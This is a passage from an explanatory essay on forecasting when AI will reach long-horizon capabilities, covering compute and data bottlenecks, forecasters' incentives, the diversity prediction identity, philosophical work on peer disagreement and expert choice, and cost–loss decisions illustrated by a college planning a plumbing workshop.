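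How much this would delay a deadline depends on what else drives progress. If growth in computing power and better algorithms each contribute half of the doublings in AI's horizon, each doubling would take twice as long once computing power stopped growing. The wait from 16 hours to 2,000 hours would rise from 1.7 years to 3.4 at the faster rate, and from 3.7 years to 7.5 at the slower one. The delay would be serious, but even the longest wait would end before 2050.

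The delay would last decades only if improvement in algorithms also slowed sharply. This could happen, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. AI that proposes a thousand ideas a day is of limited use to a company with enough computing power to test only ten. The AI Futures Project answers that AI with better research taste would pick the right ten more often.

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but the computing power available to the company was still growing, so we can infer little from this finding about what would happen if that growth stopped. Zvi adds that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked for them.

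Data may run short in some fields but not others. Developers have already trained on much of the text on the public web, but they can generate new programming and mathematics problems and have software check the answers. Nobody can check marriage counselling or the judgement behind a research plan this way. Redwood Research found unexpectedly long horizons on easily checked tasks, which fits this pattern. Before the November update, Lifland guessed that including data in the project's model would make its dates only a little later.

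People who expect a shortage of computing power would have to reconsider if growth in training compute clearly slowed for two or three years while AI's abilities kept improving at the old rate, including on tasks that software can't check. Their forecast is about what happens after the investment boom, so rapid progress during the boom isn't evidence against it.

### A missing ingredient

Some researchers think that no amount of computing power or data would be enough, because current methods lack something essential. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that machines need to learn an internal model of how the world works and use it to plan. Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, and he thinks language models produce made-up facts because they lack these. Hubert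 Dreyfus was largely right when he made a related claim about the methods of the 1960s.

Forecasters who think AI needs a missing idea can accept every benchmark result and still predict very late dates, because the date of an invention can't be extrapolated from a trend. If they give the idea a 3% chance of arriving in any year, the chance that it arrives by 2050 is 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). They could keep that estimate even if time horizons doubled every few months, as long as the horizons measured only what current methods are good at.

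But "current methods" keep changing. The acceleration Epoch AI found seems to have come from reasoning models, which developers built by adding a new kind of training to language models. A critic can say this confirms that the older models lacked something, and an optimist can reply that developers found it quickly and will probably find the next thing too. Unless critics say in advance which ability is out of reach and which kinds of system count as current, both sides can cite almost any success as evidence for their view.

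GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 already count against one version of the claim, that such models can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. The test from the 2025 pilot would be harder. If a language model trained in broadly the same way as today's beat good researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, it would be difficult to argue that it couldn't plan or handle new problems. It could still lack something that physical work requires, so the result would weaken a critic's case for a plumbing deadline much less than for a science deadline.

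### Incentives and the company forecasters keep

Forecasters' social circles may help explain their positions. The concerned group in the 2023 project came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and from the effective altruism community, a movement that has worried about advanced AI for years. Participants in both groups expected their peers to influence them, and whether those peers would change their minds was a highly informative crux. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier reason is that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but they couldn't rule out social pressure.

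Leaders of AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while the expert panel's median forecasts are for much slower progress. The leaders have a financial stake in such claims, and their employees' estimates should also be treated with caution. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them around twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express. Yet the company's progress had only about doubled. Both figures could be accurate if experiments or limited computing power slowed the work, but people are also poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help.

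Interests also affect which evidence outsiders see. Anthropic had the right to make redactions, and said they protected information that could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Publishing it might therefore have widened the disagreement among outside forecasters.

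People who warn of early dates can also have motives. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause, so a reader might suspect that they chose the date to suit the policy. The forecast could equally have come first, since anyone who expected a superhuman AI researcher next year might well want a pause. There is some evidence for this second explanation, because the project published a model with later dates in December 2025, when early ones would have served its argument better.

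## What disagreement implies about error and about decisions

AI forecasters usually still disagree after weeks of discussion, so most readers have to work with conflicting forecasts. The size of the disagreement is evidence about error, because forecasts that are far apart can't all be close to the truth.

### The least error that disagreement allows

Suppose that *n* people each give a probability *pᵢ* for an event. Their mean is *m*, and *o* is the outcome (1 or 0), as in the Brier score. Each person's error has two parts:

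*pᵢ* − *o* = (*pᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *o*)

Squaring this gives (*pᵢ* − *m*)² + (*m* − *o*)² + 2(*pᵢ* − *m*)(*m* − *o*). In the average over all *n* people, the last term disappears, because differences from a mean always add up to zero. That leaves:

average of (*pᵢ* − *o*)² = (*m* − *o*)² + average of (*pᵢ* − *m*)²

The members' average Brier score therefore equals the Brier score of the mean forecast plus the variance of the forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994).

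Suppose half of a group of experts give AI a 5% chance of doing some task by 2050, and the other half give it 60%. The mean forecast is 32.5%. Each half is 27.5 percentage points from the mean, so the variance of the forecasts is 0.275², or about 0.076.

| Outcome | Score of the 5% camp | Score of the 60% camp | Average member | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the task by 2050 | 0.903 | 0.160 | 0.531 | 0.456 |
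| AI can't do it by 2050 | 0.003 | 0.360 | 0.181 | 0.106 |

The mean forecast beats the average expert by 0.076 in either case, and we can calculate this advantage before 2050. Anyone who picks one of these experts at random should expect a worse score than the mean's. According to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), the mean also beats a random pick under many other measures of error. The guarantee covers the ordinary mean, not the median that some survey analysts prefer.

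A reader who can tell which camp is right will do better than the mean. But just to match the mean, the reader would have to choose the more accurate camp at least 60% of the time if AI turns out to be able to do the task, and 71% of the time if it can't.

The identity also applies to dates. If half of the experts say 2032 and half say 2062, the mean is 2047 and the standard deviation is 15 years. The experts' typical error (the square root of their average squared error) must then be at least 15 years, whatever the true date is. This quantifies Katja Grace's remark that most of the researchers' individual forecasts must be fairly inaccurate.

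The mean forecast can still be inaccurate. If AI can do the task by 2050, it scores 0.456, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Disagreement isn't valuable in itself, either. If the camps moved further apart, to 0% and 65%, the variance would rise from 0.076 to 0.106, but the mean would stay at 32.5%. The mean forecast would be no better, and the average member would do worse. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) similarly warns that making a combination of AI models more diverse can also make the models less accurate on average.

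Agreement doesn't prove accuracy. If every forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the variance among their forecasts is zero, but each forecast has a squared error of 0.81. Forecasters made a shared error of this kind when they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

A formula from Scott Page of the University of Michigan shows how much shared errors matter. The expected squared error of the mean of *n* forecasts is *B*² + *V*/*n* + *K*(*n* − 1)/*n*. *B* is the forecasters' average bias, *V* is the average variance of their individual errors, and *K* is the average covariance between two forecasters' errors, which is positive if they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose 100 people forecast a date with no bias and a typical error of 20 years each, so that *V* is 400. If their errors are independent, the mean will typically be wrong by two years. If the errors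 have a correlation of 0.5, *K* is 200 and the mean will typically be wrong by about 14 years, and asking 10,000 people instead of 100 would hardly reduce that.

### How far to move towards the other side

The identity compares the mean forecast with that of an expert picked at random, but people who have studied the evidence usually have reasons for preferring one forecast. Philosophers are divided on how much confidence someone should keep in a view when an equally qualified person disagrees.

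Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal-weight view. On this view, if you think before considering a question that you and a friend would be equally likely to be right in a disagreement about it, you should still think so once you disagree. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If you were one of them and were 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, you would end up almost certain that you were the better judge with only the disagreements themselves as evidence, which Elga considers absurd.

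Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar view with an example closer to AI forecasting. Two meteorologists have equally good records and study the same data, but one gives a 55% chance of rain and the other 45%. Christensen argues that each should move towards the other and look for an explanation of the disagreement that doesn't depend on the reasoning in dispute. By this rule, somebody who expects slow progress can't dismiss the AI Futures Project merely because it predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but could fairly point out that its staff expected too much progress in programming and research in 2025.

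People who think someone else's way of weighing the evidence is as reliable as their own have no good reason to keep their full confidence when the two lead to different conclusions, even if both are reasonable. Christensen gives the example of two doctors choosing between two diagnoses. One puts more weight on simplicity and the other on how well each diagnosis fits the data, so each is 65% confident in a different diagnosis. If a doctor thinks the colleague's way of weighing evidence is just as reliable, it would be wrong to put the patient through an excruciating treatment on the strength of the doctor's own. AI forecasters differ in much the same way, since some rely mainly on measured trends and others on how slowly the world has usually changed. Forecasters who don't consider the other approach equally reliable should be able to say why.

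However, Elga thinks that people have fewer peers than they suppose. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about many related questions. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those questions too, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable on abortion as she is. Similarly, forecasters who give probabilities of 5% and 60% probably also disagree about whether benchmarks resemble real work and whether AI can greatly speed up its own development. Each could therefore refuse to treat the other as a peer.

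Elga accepts such a refusal when two people disagree so deeply that they have no common ground from which to judge each other. AI forecasters have some common ground, because both camps can check the same settled forecasts of test scores and revenue. Those results don't clearly favour either camp's long-run view, so the equal-weight view probably requires both to move a good deal toward each other.

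Kelly (2010) objects in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* that the equal-weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. You read it correctly and say 20%, while a peer misreads it and says 80%. Under the equal-weight view, you should both then say 50%, whatever the evidence was. In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports 30%, but two peers misread it and say 70% and 90%. They meet and settle on 80%, which is reasonable under the equal-weight view although neither has found new evidence.

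Kelly argues that a reasonable response depends on both the original evidence and what other people conclude from it. He describes a mathematician who finds a correct proof and shows it to colleagues one by one. If they all independently reject it, the mathematician should become less confident, even though the proof is correct.

Kelly's objection matters more when readers can check the evidence themselves. He concedes that someone who cannot see the evidence, and knows only that two equally well-informed people say 20% and 80%, can reasonably settle on 50%. Readers of AI forecasts are in this position with the material Anthropic redacted from METR's report. But they can see for themselves that faulty tests may have held down scores on SWE-bench Verified. If a forecaster gives 5% because those scores stopped rising, a reader has good reason to give that forecast less than half the weight.

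### Goldman's tests for choosing an expert

Most readers can't evaluate all the technical evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses five kinds of evidence a novice could use to reasonably trust one expert over another: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, credentials, interests and track records.

Novices can seldom judge an expert's technical premises, but they can notice when one side keeps rebutting the other's points and gets no answer. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one, since a practised debater may only sound better informed. Readers can apply this test to forecasts for 2050 now, and can even check some of the premises, such as the number of doublings between a 16-hour time horizon and a 2,000-hour one. But doing well in the debate shows a command of today's arguments, which may not help much if progress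 in the 2040s depends on a method that nobody has invented yet.

Counting experts is easy, but their agreement may mean little. Suppose that an expert, X, believes a claim, and another expert, Y, agrees. Together their opinions multiply the odds that the claim is true by:

[P(X believes it | true) ÷ P(X believes it | false)] × [P(Y agrees with X | true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X | false)]

If the first ratio is 3 and Y is equally skilled and works independently, their agreement raises the odds that the claim is true ninefold. But if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the second ratio is 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. Goldman's extreme example is a guru whose followers repeat everything the guru says.

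AI researchers read many of the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, so 1,580 survey answers contain far fewer than 1,580 independent opinions. Nobody can measure how correlated their errors about 2050 are until the outcomes are known. Goldman thinks counting experts is most useful when nearly all of them agree, but AI researchers disagree about when AI will reach these capabilities.

Credentials depend on the judgement of other experts. A doctorate in machine learning shows that examiners were satisfied with a person's knowledge of the methods, and the title of superforecaster reflects accuracy over fairly short periods. Goldman suggests that novices can start with a few experts whose success they have verified, then trust the people those experts train or recommend. This method can't yet be applied to AI forecasts that reach 24 years ahead, because nobody has a verified record of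 success at that range.

Interests are easier to investigate. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Readers can apply this test to forecasts for 2050 because the interests already exist, both among company leaders and among critics with reputations to protect. But knowing that someone has an interest doesn't show how far to adjust the forecast. A bias that a whole field shares, such as the optimism that may lead people to become AI researchers, is even harder to detect.

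According to Goldman, track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can't yet check a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. Novices can likewise check an astronomer's earlier predictions once their dates have passed and, if those were right, infer that the astronomer has a method that works. The inference extends to 2130 because the same method predicts eclipses next year and a century from now.

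AI forecasters have no method known to work for both short-range and long-range forecasts, and their short-range accuracy has shown no link with their long-range views. Their forecasts for 2050 cannot yet be checked against outcomes.

Readers can therefore fully check only the forecasters' arguments and interests now, and careful forecasters who give 5% and 60% might pass both tests. A reader who can't tell which of them is more reliable has no better starting point than a figure near the mean. By Kelly's argument, the reader can then adjust that figure for any obvious mistakes.

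### When disagreement changes a decision

Planners can sometimes make a good decision without knowing which camp is right. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that an event with probability *p* would cause. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*, so the precaution is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

This is the cost–loss rule used in weather forecasting. It assumes that the precaution prevents the entire loss and that the planner cares only about the average result. If the precaution prevents only half of the loss, the threshold doubles. If the loss would bankrupt the planner, they should act at a lower probability than the rule gives.

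Disagreement between the 5% and 60% camps changes the choice only if *C*/*L* lies between those two figures. Suppose a college is about to build a workshop for training plumbers and will lose €10 million if robots take over plumbing by 2050. For an extra €3 million, it could construct a building that would suit other courses just as well, so the threshold *C*/*L* is 30%. We assume for now that customers will switch to robots as soon as robots can do the work. Without the flexible building, the 5% camp expects a loss of €0.5 million and the 60% camp expects a loss of €6 million, so only the 60% camp would pay the extra €3 million.

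The mean forecast, 32.5%, is barely above the threshold for choosing the flexible building. The college would choose differently if it gave the 60% camp less than about 45% of the weight, so here it has to judge how far to trust each camp.

If the flexible building cost only €200,000 extra, the threshold would be 2% and both camps would choose that building, so the college could ignore the dispute. It could also ignore the dispute if the building cost €8 million extra, because the threshold would be 80% and neither camp would choose it.

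The college also has to use the probability that robots will replace plumbers, rather than the probability that they could. If capable robots have only a 50% chance of taking over the work by 2050, one camp's figure falls from 60% to 30% and the other's from 5% to 2.5%. Even the camp that expects capable robots would then expect the flexible building, at a cost of €3 million, only to break even.

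### Plans that suit both camps

When the threshold does lie between the camps, a planner can look for a plan that gives an acceptable result whichever camp is right. This example again assumes that customers switch at once, and that the college could halve the loss by installing movable walls and pipes for €1 million. The table gives the expected cost of each plan, including the expected loss.

| Plan | If the chance is 5% | If it is 32.5% | If it is 60% |
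|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workshop | €0.5 million | €3.25 million | €6 million |
| Movable walls and pipes | €1.25 million | €2.63 million | €4 million |
| Fully flexible building | €3 million | €3 million | €3 million |

The movable walls are the cheapest plan at the mean probability, and at any probability between 20% and 40%, though neither camp would choose them. They also limit how much the college can overspend. Whichever camp's probability is right, they cost at most €1 million more than the best plan, compared with €2.5 million for the fully flexible building and €3 million for the ordinary workshop.

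The movable walls protect the college in this way, but they are not the best choice under either camp's forecast. If the 5% camp is right, they cost €0.75 million more than the ordinary workshop. An organisation that hedged in the same way on twenty such decisions would spend an extra €15 million.

The compromise also protects the college only if the true probability is near the range the camps cover. If both camps' estimates are far too low and the true chance is 90%, the movable walls have an expected cost of €5.5 million, €2.5 million more than the fully flexible building.

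Postponing part of the decision can also suit both camps. The college could build an ordinary workshop and reconsider in 2036, when it will know whether robots can manage simple repairs in occupied homes. Waiting costs more if altering a finished building is expensive, and it helps little if both camps expect the same results by 2036.
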